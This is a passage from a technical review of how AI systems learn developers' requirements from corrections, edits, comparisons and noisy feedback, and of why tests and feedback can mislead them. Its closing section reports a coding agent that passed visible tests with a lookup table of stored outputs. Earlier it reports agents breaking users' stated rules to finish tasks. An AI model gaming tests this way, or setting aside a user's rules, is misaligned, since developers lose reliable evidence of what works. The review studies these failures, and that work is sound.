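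5. It encloses the remaining half in a new ellipsoid and goes back to step 2.

Suppose the developer's weights are (1/3, −1), which have the same ratio as (1, −3), and the tolerated loss is 0.1. The algorithm requires the properties of each option to add up to no more than 1, so count a speed gain and a broken interface as 1/2 each. These tasks have no reward of their own:

| Options | Guess | Agent proposes | Developer demonstrates | New guess |
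|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | (0, 0) | A | B | (−0.33, −0.33) |
| B or C | (−0.33, −0.33) | B | C | (0.11, −0.56) |

The guess of (0, 0) rates A and B equally, so we assume the agent proposes A. The correction shows that something about A is bad, but not whether it is the speed or the broken interface, so the new guess penalizes both. The agent then rejects patch C because it is fast. After the second correction, both weights have the right sign.

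The agent's guess still treats a broken interface as five times as important as speed, instead of three times. Suppose a patch has a speed gain of 0.8 and does 0.2 of damage to an interface. The agent's guess gives the patch a score of −0.02, so the agent proposes to leave the code alone. The patch is worth 0.07 to the developer, so leaving the code alone loses 0.07. This is below the tolerated loss of 0.1, so the developer says nothing and the agent's guess doesn't change.

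We can limit the number of surprises by comparing volumes. With *d* weights, the ellipsoid starts as a ball of radius √*d*. Each surprise shrinks its volume to at most *e*<sup>−1/(2(*d*+1))</sup> of what it was. It can't shrink forever, because a surprise means that the proposal was more than ε worse than the best option. Changing every weight by less than ε/2 changes the comparison between two options by less than ε, so a cut never removes weights that close to the real ones. The ellipsoid therefore always has at least the volume of a ball of radius ε/4, and the number of surprises *M* satisfies

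*M* ≤ 2*d*(*d* + 1) ln(4√*d* / ε).

For three weights and a tolerated loss of 0.1, this gives at most 101 surprises. The number is high partly because the new ellipsoid has to cover more than the half that remains, so each surprise is guaranteed to remove only about 12% of the volume.

No algorithm can guarantee a number of surprises that grows more slowly than *d* log(1/ε). To prove this, Amin and colleagues imagine an opponent who chooses tasks that each test one weight. The opponent adjusts each task's own reward so that the agent has an even chance of being wrong. A round of *d* such tasks causes *d*/2 surprises on average and halves the uncertainty about each weight, and the opponent can continue for about log(1/ε) rounds. Their algorithm's bound grows roughly with the square of *d*, so a better algorithm may exist.

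### When the agent chooses the tasks

An agent that can choose its own tasks can attach a known bonus to a broken interface and see whether the developer accepts it, rather than wait for a surprise. If a bonus of 0.5 is enough and a bonus of 0.25 is not, the weight lies between −0.5 and −0.25. This is a binary search, like the one for the ticket threshold. The weight is initially known only to lie between −1 and 1, and each demonstration halves that range. The midpoint of the range could be wrong by as much as 0.125 after three demonstrations but by at most 0.0625 after four, so four are enough to find the weight to within 0.1.

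Amin and colleagues design tasks that do this for all the weights at once, so the number of demonstrations doesn't depend on how many weights there are. But each demonstration contains a separate decision for every weight, so with three weights, the developer makes 12 decisions in the four demonstrations.

ε means different things in these two figures, so they don't show that choosing the tasks makes learning 25 times as fast. In the bound of 101 surprises, ε is the loss that the person tolerates on a task, and the agent may never learn the weights exactly, as the example showed. In the binary search, ε is the largest error in any weight. Amin and colleagues connect the two by proving that if no possible task could surprise the person any more, every weight in the guess is within ε of the real one. An agent that has to take whatever tasks arrive can't ensure that it reaches that point.

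The basic version also assumes that the person demonstrates a complete policy, which covers what they would do in every situation the task might lead to. In a more realistic version, the person shows only one run, starting from the point where the agent went wrong. If they started from the beginning, they might never reach the problem. Because each run also depends on chance, the agent combines a batch of runs before each cut, which multiplies the bound by a factor on the order of 1/ε<sup>2</sup>.

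In all these versions, the person has to recognise a bad proposal. Amin and colleagues suggest that a mistake the person doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as one. That is hard to accept for software, because the developer may not hear about a broken interface until weeks later.

### Rewards that depend on history

The scores so far depend only on what a patch does. Some requirements also depend on what happened before, such as "run the tests after the last edit and before merging". Merging is good or bad depending on the order of earlier events, so no fixed weight for merging can express this. A reward automaton can, because it keeps track of the relevant history in its states and gives out rewards as it moves between them:

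| State | After an edit | After a test run | After a merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested | untested, reward 0 | tested, reward 0 | untested, reward 0 |
| Tested | untested, reward 0 | tested, reward 0 | untested, reward 1 |

The sequence "edit, test, merge" earns 1, while "edit, test, edit, merge" earns nothing.

*Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses L\*, the algorithm that learned "no write after close", to learn such automata. Trial and error replaces the human teacher. To answer a membership question about a sequence of events and rewards, the agent tries to make those events happen. It gives itself an artificial reward for each step of the sequence it completes, so that it learns to reach the end. If it fails in 500 attempts, it answers "no", and corrects the answer if the sequence occurs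 later. To answer an equivalence question, it acts on the proposed automaton until the environment gives a reward that the automaton did not predict.

Xu and colleagues prove that a reward automaton can represent any history-dependent reward if episodes have a limited length and the reward takes a limited number of values. The automaton in their proof has a separate state for nearly every step of every possible history, so it could be far too large to read.

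Xu and colleagues tested the method on a 9 by 12 grid representing an office, where the agent had to visit places in a certain order. On two of three tasks, it found the best behaviour after about 0.2 million and 1.8 million steps, while three other methods never did in the time allowed. On the hardest task, it took about 4.0 million steps, about 11% fewer than the 4.5 million the best alternative needed. Their introduction says the method was at worst 88.8% faster, but 4.0 million is about 89% of 4.5 million, not 89% less.

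The proof that the method eventually succeeds requires episodes whose length grows exponentially with the number of locations. For 108 squares, that means more than 10<sup>32</sup> steps, while the office tests used episodes of 200 to 800 steps. The tests are therefore the only evidence that the method works with episodes of practical length. The method also needs an environment that already gives the right reward. A developer who is still working out what to reward can't score millions of steps by hand.

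### Three ways to use an edit

Developers already give feedback on AI-written code as part of their normal work. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) cites research on developers at Google who accepted changes from an AI assistant. These developers then edited the code themselves in 62% of cases and gave the assistant a new instruction in 12%. A system that learns only from developers' instructions would miss most of these corrections.

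*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to learn from an edit. A model can learn to imitate the edited text, to prefer the edited text to the original, or to produce text that users edit less.

Misra and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model for the comparison. Two texts *y* and *y*′ can form a pair because the model wrote *y* and the user changed it to *y*′, or the other way round. Misra and colleagues assume that changes from the worse text to the better one are more common than the reverse, in proportion to how much more likely an ideal model would be to write the better text. It follows that

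P(*y*′ over *y*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>*c*(*y*′) − *c*(*y*)</sup>),

where *c* is the amount of editing that a text can be expected to need. The less editing a text needs, the higher its score.

They tested the approach on summaries and emails, with a language model playing the user. A thorough editor fixed everything that didn't match the user's preferences, while a partial editor fixed only some of it. After training on one kind of editor, each system wrote 200 new texts for a thorough editor. The table shows how much editing these needed, as a share of the text's length:

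| Training | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, partial | Emails, thorough | Emails, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edited text to the original | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switch between these three systems | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation hardly helped with summaries when the editor was partial, because the edited texts still had faults. Training on comparisons requires only that the edit was an improvement, but when the editor was thorough, comparisons alone made summaries worse than no training. The system in the last row tried the other trained systems in turn and increasingly used the one whose texts needed the least editing. It never fell far behind the best system, though it was never the best itself.

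Misra and colleagues did not test learning from the cost, because it was difficult to implement. They present coding assistants as an application, but their experiments include no code and no human editors.

### What developers do with AI-written code

Liang and colleagues collected 53,600 edits that 1,141 developers made to AI-written code in an ordinary code editor. Developers changed what the code did in 56% of the recorded versions, improved its quality in 14%, adjusted details such as names and values in 10%, and removed the code in 9%. They abandoned 31% of the AI's suggestions within 15 minutes of accepting them, and 21% of first edits removed the suggestion.

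These deletions are hard to learn from. Changing a set back into a list shows what was wrong, but deleting the whole patch shows only that the developer found it worse than no patch or not worth fixing. Liang and colleagues argue that a model should therefore infer what the developer wants as early as the first edit, before the developer deletes the patch.

To test this, they gave models a suggestion and the developer's first edit, and asked for the final code. The real projects had no tests, so the researchers could measure only how closely a prediction resembled the developer's final code. They also wrote 15 small problems with known answers. On these, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.71 out of 1, DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 0.69, and the best of the smaller models they trained on the developers' edits scored 0.53.

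In 71% of their errors, the large models undid the developer's edit and went back to the original suggestion. In one problem, the developer had started typing a comment above a line that stops a program from comparing a number with itself. DeepSeek deleted the unfinished comment and rewrote the loop. Under the choice model, the edit was strong evidence against the original suggestion, but DeepSeek restored it. The trained models instead changed nothing after the developer's edit in 26% of their errors.

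Other systems learn from whether a developer accepts a suggestion. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 66,329 suggestions from a large technology company to predict acceptance before the developer sees the code. Their model was right 92.2% of the time on a set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections. The improvement they report implies that a language model asked directly was right about 49% of the time, no better than chance.

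The high accuracy is less encouraging for learning a reward function, because the strongest predictors were the version of the code editor and how often the developer had accepted suggestions before. Some developers also told the company that they rejected suggestions for arriving too slowly or too often. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) goes further and predicts acceptance without looking at the code or the prompt, using signals such as how often the developer pauses or presses undo.

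These predictions can spare developers some interruptions. But if a system treats every rejection as evidence against the code, it will underrate code that was rejected because the connection was slow or the developer accepts very little.

Developers of such tools can also set the reward by hand. *NES* (2025) trains a model to suggest a developer's next edit. The model gets a reward of 1 if its suggestion exactly matches the recorded edit, partial credit if it is similar, and −1 otherwise. An equally good edit that looks different can therefore earn −1.

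### Learning from code that survives review

A code review is a more considered judgment than a keystroke. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic, a model that predicts how well a coding agent has done, on about 152,000 stretches of real work, each running from a user's request to the agent's report that it has finished. Signs of success include the project accepting the agent's changes and code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remain in the final version. If the agent wrote 40 lines and 30 remain, code survival is 0.75.

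Survival assigns credit more precisely than acceptance does, because a project may accept a set of changes after a person has rewritten most of it. But only 4% of the stretches had a survival figure, so Wang and colleagues had a language model label every stretch for 24 features, such as whether the agent misunderstood the request or the user asked to undo its work. The critic learned to predict both these labels and survival.

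They then had the critic choose the best of eight attempts at problems from SWE-bench Verified. The table covers the 148 problems on which some attempts succeeded and others failed. The middle column gives the chance that the critic scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure in real use, where success means code survival:

| What the critic learned from | Ranks real outcomes correctly | Picks a working solution |
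|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests only | 45% | 45.6% |
| Survival | 65% | 63.6% |
| Survival and the 24 features | 69% | 73.8% |
| Nothing (random choice) | 50% | 57.9% |

A critic trained only on benchmark tests was useless for predicting whether developers would keep the code. It did worse than chance at choosing solutions even on SWE-bench, where tests decide what is correct. Success in real use evidently involves more than passing tests, although 69% is still far from reliable.

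The figures in the third row come from the most successful of three ways of training on survival, which counted code as a success only if all of it survived. When the critic was trained instead to predict the exact share that survived, it ranked 51% of real outcomes correctly and picked a working solution for 45.6% of the problems. This makes the 73.8% look somewhat fragile. Wang and colleagues also used the critic to select examples for training a coding agent, which then solved 239 of 500 problems instead of 233, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

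Survival does not always mean approval, since code may survive because nobody read it carefully, and a change in the project's direction may remove good code. Wang and colleagues treat survival as a signal to learn from, not as proof that the code is correct. A later section covers whether a system can safely optimise such a score.

### Keeping a correction as a rule

Developers also correct coding agents in words, for example by telling them to delete temporary files before finishing. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns such corrections into rules instead of weights. It decides whether a correction should last, whether it applies to one project or all projects, and what exceptions it has. Where possible, it also creates an automatic check. To test the check, it generates examples that obey the rule, break it or fall outside it, and a separate language model call labels them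 without being given the intended answers. The system activates the check only if the labels match the intended answers and the check gives the right result on every example.

Zhou and colleagues first measured whether agents follow preferences that their users have already expressed. From 32 long transcripts of real work with coding agents, they built 19 tasks with 29 checks, and ran them with six models:

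| What the agent received | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 31.6% |
| Earlier corrections retrieved by a memory tool | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules in plain English | 54.0% |
| All the rules in plain English | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit checks | 70.1% |

Even when agents had the right rule, they broke it nearly half the time. Some repeated the rule in their plan but didn't apply it. Others recognised it but treated it as less important than finishing the task.

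In a larger test with simulated users, Zhou and colleagues let the system learn from corrections, then gave it new tasks without further corrections. On the ClawArena benchmark with GPT-5.6 Sol, agents violated 39.2% of applicable preferences, compared with 81.5% for the next best method, and did about as well on the tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the violation rate was still 68.8%.

A check can stop an agent from putting the task ahead of the user's rule, a trade-off the user didn't ask for. This works for a requirement to delete temporary files, but not for a developer who would accept a broken interface in exchange for a large enough speed gain, because a check that always rejects broken interfaces would also reject a patch that breaks one but saves a day.

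## What happens when feedback is wrong or the learner cannot express the requirement?

Most of the methods described so far assume that the user answers correctly, that the right program or reward function is among the candidates, and that the learner has an accurate model of how people give feedback. Any of these assumptions can fail, and a method that handles one failure may not handle another.

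### When one answer in twenty is wrong

If a user answers 20 yes-or-no questions, and each answer independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. A learner that discards every candidate that contradicts an answer will discard the intended program after a single mistake.

The learner can ask each question more than once, or it can wait for further contradictions before it discards a candidate:

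| Rule | Chance of losing the intended program in 20 questions | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Discard a candidate after one contradiction | 64% | none |
| Ask each question until two answers agree | 14% | about 42 answers instead of 20 |
| Discard a candidate after two contradictions | 26% | more wrong candidates survive, so the learner needs more questions |
| Discard a candidate after three contradictions | 8% | even more wrong candidates survive |

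New questions can be more efficient than repeated ones. Identifying one of the 16 ticket thresholds took four questions when every answer was right. If one answer may be wrong, repeating each question until two answers agree can take nine questions, while the theoretical minimum is seven. With *n* questions, each threshold can produce *n* + 1 different series of answers, one with no mistake and *n* with a single mistake. No series may fit two thresholds, so 16(*n* + 1) can't exceed 2<sup>*n*</sup>, the number of possible series. The smallest *n* that satisfies this is seven.

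Probabilistic weights also tolerate wrong answers, but without a fixed limit on mistakes. After each answer, the learner multiplies a candidate's weight by 0.95 if the candidate agrees and by 0.05 if it doesn't. Suppose `keep_one` and `drop_repeated` start with equal weights, and the user answers five questions on which they differ. Four answers agree with `drop_repeated` and one, given by mistake, agrees with `keep_one`. The weights then favour `drop_repeated` by 19<sup>3</sup>, or 6,859, to 1. With an assumed error rate of 30% instead of 5%, the odds would be only about 13 to 1.

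A tool like Socrates could also recover from a wrong answer this way. After one wrong answer, the intended program matches one fewer answer than any rival that fits them all. A correct answer to a question on which the two programs differ brings them level, and a second such answer puts the intended program ahead. Recovery therefore takes about two extra questions, provided that the tool keeps the intended program as a candidate and asks those questions.

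A synthesizer that builds programs instead of choosing from a list can penalize a program for each example it contradicts and for its length, then return the program with the smallest total penalty. Suppose the organiser of the prize draw gives ten lists and makes a mistake in one. `drop_repeated` contradicts that example, while a longer program with a special case for that list fits all ten. If the special case adds a larger penalty than one contradiction, the synthesizer returns `drop_repeated`. But it would do the same if the odd example were a real exception, like the seller who prints every ticket twice, so it makes sense to ask the organiser about the example again before ignoring it.

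### Asking again does not correct a misunderstanding

These calculations assume independent mistakes. In the TiCoder study, half of the people who had to supply the smallest number missing from [1,2,4,6] typed 3 instead of 0. Someone who has overlooked the 0 will probably type 3 again if the tool repeats the question. A learner that treats the two answers as independent then becomes more confident in the wrong program.

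Asking several people helps only if most of them are right. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged whether generated assertions were correct. They accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and reported similar confidence in both cases. If three programmers with these accuracies voted independently, taking the majority view would raise accuracy to about 83% on correct assertions but leave it at about 48.5% on incorrect ones. Poor explanations could make matters worse, since they lowered the odds of an accurate judgment by 42% while raising confidence.

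Language models that review code have the same weakness. According to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), their mistakes are systematic, and their wrong approvals concentrate on particular types of bug. Running the same reviewer five times may therefore repeat the same mistakes. Combining different reviewers can help more. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested AI agents on 265 code changes that each introduced a security flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol with a security tool from OpenAI found 47.5% of the flaws. Together, the agents found 91.3%, but this is a best case, because somebody would have to sort the real flaws from all the agents' false alarms.

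The system can uncover a misunderstanding by asking about the same requirement in another form. Someone who typed 3 might answer "yes" to "Is 0 missing from this list?" and notice the conflict. If the user has changed their mind, as happens with criteria drift, the system should replace the old answer with the new one rather than keep both.

### A requirement outside the learner's vocabulary

The learner in the last section scored patches by their speed gain and the number of interfaces they broke. Suppose patch D is as fast as patch C and keeps the interface, but gets its speed by storing entrants' phone numbers in a file that anyone on the server can read. The developer rejects it for that reason.

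The learner has no feature for privacy, so it can only attribute the rejection to speed or interfaces. With weights of (1, −3), patch D scores 1, and the developer would reject it with probability 0.27. With weights of (−1, −3), it scores −1 and the probability is 0.73. After five such rejections, the odds favour the second hypothesis, that the developer dislikes fast programs, by 148 to 1 if the two started equal. The learner will then reject patch C as well.

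The learner can discover its mistake if the developer also accepts patches like C. The learner cannot distinguish C from D, so it gives both the same probability *p* of acceptance, whatever its weights. The probability that the developer accepts C and rejects D is then *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 1/4. Deciding each patch by a coin toss also gives 1/4, so no hypothesis explains these choices better than chance.

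Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turn this sign into a method. Their robot assumes that a person chooses the movement *x* with probability

P(*x* given θ, β) = *e*<sup>−β*C*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*)</sup> / Σ<sub>*x*′</sub> *e*<sup>−β*C*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*′)</sup>,

where *C*<sub>θ</sub> is the cost of a movement under the weights θ. The number β measures how consistently the person follows those weights. At 0 they act at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the best movement. The Bradley-Terry formula, as we used it, fixes β at 1. Bobu and colleagues infer β together with the weights, which they scale to a fixed length because doubling the weights would have the same effect as doubling β.

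If β is low for every set of weights, the robot concludes that it doesn't understand the person. It can then ask for clarification or ignore the input. A probabilistic learner ignores the input automatically, because at β = 0 the input is equally likely under every hypothesis and so doesn't change the learner's belief.

Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf, past a laptop, to a table. The robot's three features were movement efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop.

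| What people tried to demonstrate | Did the robot have this feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | yes | the right weights with high β, from 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from your body | no | low β for all weights |
| Keep the cup away from your body, from another starting position | no | "avoid the laptop" with high β from some demonstrations, low β from others |
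| Keep the cup close to the table | yes | unclear from one demonstration, the right weights from all 12 together |

When the starting position changed, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently learned the wrong lesson from them, much as the learner did from patch D. The table task caused the opposite problem. The robot had the right feature, but it expected people to push the cup straight down and keep it low. Most lowered it gradually, so the robot rated them as careless.

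### Learning less from a push the robot cannot explain

People can also correct a robot by pushing it as it moves. The robot has to react quickly, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β from how efficient the push was:

β = *k* / (2λ(|*u*|<sup>2</sup> − |*u*\*|<sup>2</sup>)).

Here *u* is the actual push, *u*\* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, *k* is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is a penalty for effort. Suppose the robot knows only about height. A push of 1 unit down and 0.5 sideways has a squared length of 1.25. A push of 1 unit straight down would have changed the height by the same amount and has a squared length of 1, so the difference is 0.25. If the person instead pushes 1 unit down and 3 sideways, the difference is 9. The estimate of β is then 36 times lower, which suggests that the person cares about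 something other than height.

Bobu and colleagues used pushes from another 12 people to measure typical values of β when the robot has the relevant feature and when it doesn't. The values were significantly higher when it had the feature. In a final study, 12 participants corrected either the height of the cup or its angle. One version of the robot learned from every push, and the other learned less from pushes with a low β.

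When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the cautious version came significantly closer to the desired movement (*p* = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two versions did equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious version, but they didn't think it was better at understanding them or completing the task. This makes sense because the method stops the robot from learning the wrong lesson but doesn't teach it the right one. Participants also saw the desired movement and were told exactly what to correct, so their input was probably clearer than ordinary feedback.

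### Missing feature or careless user?

A low β may mean that the robot lacks a feature, that the person is careless, or that the formula describes people badly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of the person. It can also fail to detect that anything is wrong, particularly if the robot considers a wide range of hypotheses, because one of them may fit a single correction fairly well by coincidence. The only solution they see is to collect more, and more varied, input until no wrong hypothesis can explain all of it.

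For software, it also helps to look for a pattern in the unexplained answers. If the developer makes random slips 5% of the time, the chance of rejecting five patches like D by accident is about 1 in 3 million. Repeating a question can reveal a slip, because a careless user will probably answer differently the second time. A user with a missing requirement will give the same answer, but so will one who has misunderstood the question. The system therefore has to ask for a reason and offer an answer such as "none of these", which Socrates does not offer.

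Even if the developer explains that patch D exposes phone numbers, the learner still needs a way to recognise other patches that do so. CEDAR's rules, for example, can refer only to events that Minecraft records, however many counterexamples a person supplies. A new feature for privacy would have to detect personal data in code and trace where the program sends it.

In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) deliberately limit the kinds of rules that users can state. Their tool is for people who build web apps by prompting a language model and judge the result by using the app. These users click on parts of the app to state rules such as "clicking this button must update the stored total". The rules can refer to visible elements, stored data and calls to outside services, and the tool can check them without running the app. In a preliminary study, they found 23 distinct failures in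 generated apps, and the rules could fully express and check 11 of them. Some of the others involved actions such as dragging a card into an archive, which may require running the app to check.

FlowCheck then caught all 30 faults that the researchers planted in four apps, while the best language model caught 26. Those faults all violated rules that FlowCheck could express, so the result doesn't measure how well it catches the other 12 kinds of failure.

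Adding every conceivable feature in advance could mean many more surprises. Amin and colleagues' upper bound on the number of surprises rises from 101 to 1,064 when the number of weights goes from three to ten. Bobu and colleagues suggest starting with a simple set of hypotheses and switching to a richer one when nothing in the simple set fits, so that the learner adds features only when it has evidence that it needs them.

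### When the model of the person is wrong

A learner that has every relevant feature can still misinterpret people's feedback. The robot in Anand and Saisubramanian's study sometimes asks which of two actions is safer. If both are unsafe, the person picks one at random, and the robot records that action as acceptable. The person has answered as well as the question allows, but the robot wrongly assumes that people choose only acceptable actions.

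Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how accurate the model of the person needs to be. They measure its error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> π\*(*a*) ln(π\*(*a*) / π(*a*)),

where π\*(*a*) is the probability that the person really takes action *a* and π(*a*) is the probability in the learner's model. *D* is 0 if the two always agree.

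The first theorem applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any set of observations, and any limit on *D* above zero, there could be a person who stays within that limit in every situation but whose reward function differs from the inferred one by a squared error of more than half the largest possible. The observed actions are also the ones this person was most likely to take, so an unlucky sample doesn't explain the error.

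Hong and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. A person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the unknown weight determines whether they prefer high or low numbers. They pick 1, so the learner infers that they like high numbers. In fact they like low numbers but greatly overvalue a tiny interval around 1. The interval can be so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly differs from the model, yet the only observed choice falls inside it. This requires an odd quirk exactly where the learner happened to look, and Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely in practice.

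Their second theorem gives a condition under which small modelling errors do limited harm. If θ\* is the true set of weights and θ the inferred one, the expected squared error satisfies

E|θ − θ\*|<sup>2</sup> ≤ 2*D*/*c*.

*D* is an average over the situations the person encounters, and *c* measures how sharply the probabilities of the person's actions change with the weights. If *c* is 2 and *D* is 0.01, the squared error is at most 0.01, so a single weight is typically off by no more than 0.1.

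With plenty of data, this bound can be derived as follows. Let *L*(θ) be the average of −ln π(*a*) over the person's actions, which measures how badly the model predicts them. Because people are partly unpredictable, even a perfect model has some minimum *L*, and the true weights exceed it by exactly *D*. The learner picks the weights with the lowest *L*, which can be at most *D* lower than at the true weights. If *L* rises by at least (*c*/2) times the squared distance from its lowest point, the squared distance between the learned and true weights is at most 2*D*/*c*.

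The condition therefore fails if *L* is flat in some direction. For example, comparisons between patches A and B alone can't distinguish the weights (1, −3) from (0, −2), so *c* is 0 and the bound guarantees nothing. *L* could also have two low points. Hong and colleagues describe a small maze in which going up is the best move if a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A move up is therefore consistent with two separate ranges of rewards. The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates, so it doesn't cover the case of a missing feature.

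Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the learner's model of human behaviour affect the reward it infers. They used simulated mazes and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. Some simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping in the maze or cared too much about quick rewards. Others misjudged the spacecraft's engines or were still learning the game. The learner assumed that they all behaved nearly optimally. In all cases, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

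They also recorded 10 real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching a pad off to one side. The estimate of the pad's position improved steadily as the researchers made the learner's model of the player less like an ideal player and more like these people. This is encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number to infer. The result also shows only that a better model helps, and a designer still has to find one. For a coding tool, that would mean modelling when developers are busy, what they check and which faults they overlook.

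### Users report the failures they notice

Suppose a developer with weights of (1, −3) notices a broken interface only half the time. They choose patch B over patch A with probability 0.88 when they notice it and 0.27 when they don't, because patch A then looks faster and no worse. On average, they choose B about 57% of the time. A learner that is given the correct weight for speed but assumes the developer always notices the broken interface will estimate the weight for interfaces as −1.3 instead of −3. More comparisons of this kind will increase its confidence in the wrong estimate. A check like Bobu and colleagues' would also miss the error, because a weight of −1.3 correctly predicts how often the developer chooses each patch.

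The same applies to silence. If 20% of an agent's changes contain a fault and the user notices 90% of faults, a change that draws no complaint still has about a 2% chance of being faulty. If the user notices only half, the chance is about 11%. Many learners start by assuming that no complaint means no fault. Anand and Saisubramanian's robot, for instance, assumes that none of its actions cause damage until feedback suggests otherwise.

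Complaints can also be one-sided, because entrants object to wrongly voided tickets but not to copied ones that stay in the draw. A learner that treats complaints as a fair sample of its mistakes will gradually move from `drop_repeated` to `keep_one`, the program the organiser didn't want.

Faults in AI-written software can be hard to notice because the program appears to work. In one of Vir and colleagues' examples, a shopping app responds to a promotional code with "Discount applied!" but neither displays nor saves the new total. All three systems they tested produced image galleries that stored a user's favourites by position, so different pictures could be marked as favourites after a reload. The researchers found these failures by checking each app against expectations they had written beforehand, so their study shows that such failures occur, but not how often ordinary users would miss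 them.

*From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 people who build software with AI, from non-developers to professionals. People at every level knew that AI-written code can be risky, but their ability to test and debug it seemed to depend on programming experience. These were self-reports, which may be unreliable. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges*, people who could program still accepted about half of the incorrect assertions. This figure doesn't apply directly to software in use, because judging a single assertion is different from using a whole app. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) describes students who committed AI-written code because it seemed to work and found the errors only when the program ran.

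A system can't rely on asking users how sure they are. In the experiment for *HiLDe* (2025), an assistant that shows programmers alternative ways to write their code, participants wrote more secure code with HiLDe than with an ordinary assistant. Their average confidence was nearly the same, at 4.4 with HiLDe and 4.5 without it, so it couldn't be used to tell which code was safer.

AI reviews may not direct people's attention to the right faults either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who received reviews written by a language model found more minor problems, but did not find more of the serious ones or save any time. Explanations in plain English may not be enough for people who can't read code. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), which had business users judge such explanations, suggests that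 other ways of presenting the code may support more reliable judgments.

A system can correct for silence by asking about a random sample of the results that nobody complained about. The organiser of the draw might check ten randomly chosen tickets, including some that the program kept. People will miss faults in this sample too, but the system can estimate how many by planting known faults in it. If a reviewer finds 6 of 10 planted faults and also reports 12 real ones, the sample probably contains about 20 real faults. This estimate is too low if the real faults are harder to spot than the planted ones, which is likely when they violate a requirement that nobody has thought of.

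## Is it enough to add a check for every failure found?

When someone does notice a failure, the obvious response is to add a test for it. The organiser of the prize draw finds a copied ticket in the results and adds a test that [1,2,3,2,4] must give [1,3,4]. A program that handles only that list would also pass. Few programmers would write such a program, but a coding agent that keeps revising its program until the tests pass might do so.

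### Searching for anything that passes

Suppose an agent makes independent attempts at a task and stops at the first one that passes the tests. Each attempt has a probability *p* of being right and a probability *q* of being wrong but passing anyway. If right attempts always pass, the share of passes that are wrong is

*q* / (*p* + *q*).

With *q* at 2%, this gives:

| Chance that an attempt is right | Average attempts until one passes | Share of passes that are wrong |
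|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 4% |
| 10% | 8.3 | 17% |
| 1% | 33 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 48 | 95% |

The tests let through the same 2% of attempts in every row, but on the hardest task almost everything that passes is wrong. A single attempt at that task has only a 2% chance of producing a wrong program that passes. But if the agent can make up to 100 attempts, the chance that it ends up with a wrong program is about 84%.

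More tests lower *q*, but a hard task needs extremely good tests. For only 5% of the passing programs in the last row to be wrong, no more than about one attempt in 19,000 could produce a wrong program that passes.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that when wrong solutions can pass the tests, repeated attempts can reach only a limited accuracy, however much computing power is available. On HumanEval and MBPP, weaker models had higher rates of these wrong passes, so no number of attempts would bring them up to the single-attempt accuracy of a strong enough model. In mathematics, a model can similarly reach the right final answer by faulty reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that this became more common as the problems got harder.

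The formula assumes that the agent tries things blindly. An agent that can read the tests can write code specifically to pass them, which raises *q*. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for individual features, and kept back other tests that combined the same features. On one task, an agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. In the same run, it produced a program that looked up stored outputs for the visible tests and passed 97% of them, but none of the hidden ones. The search procedure compared only visible scores, so it chose the lookup program.

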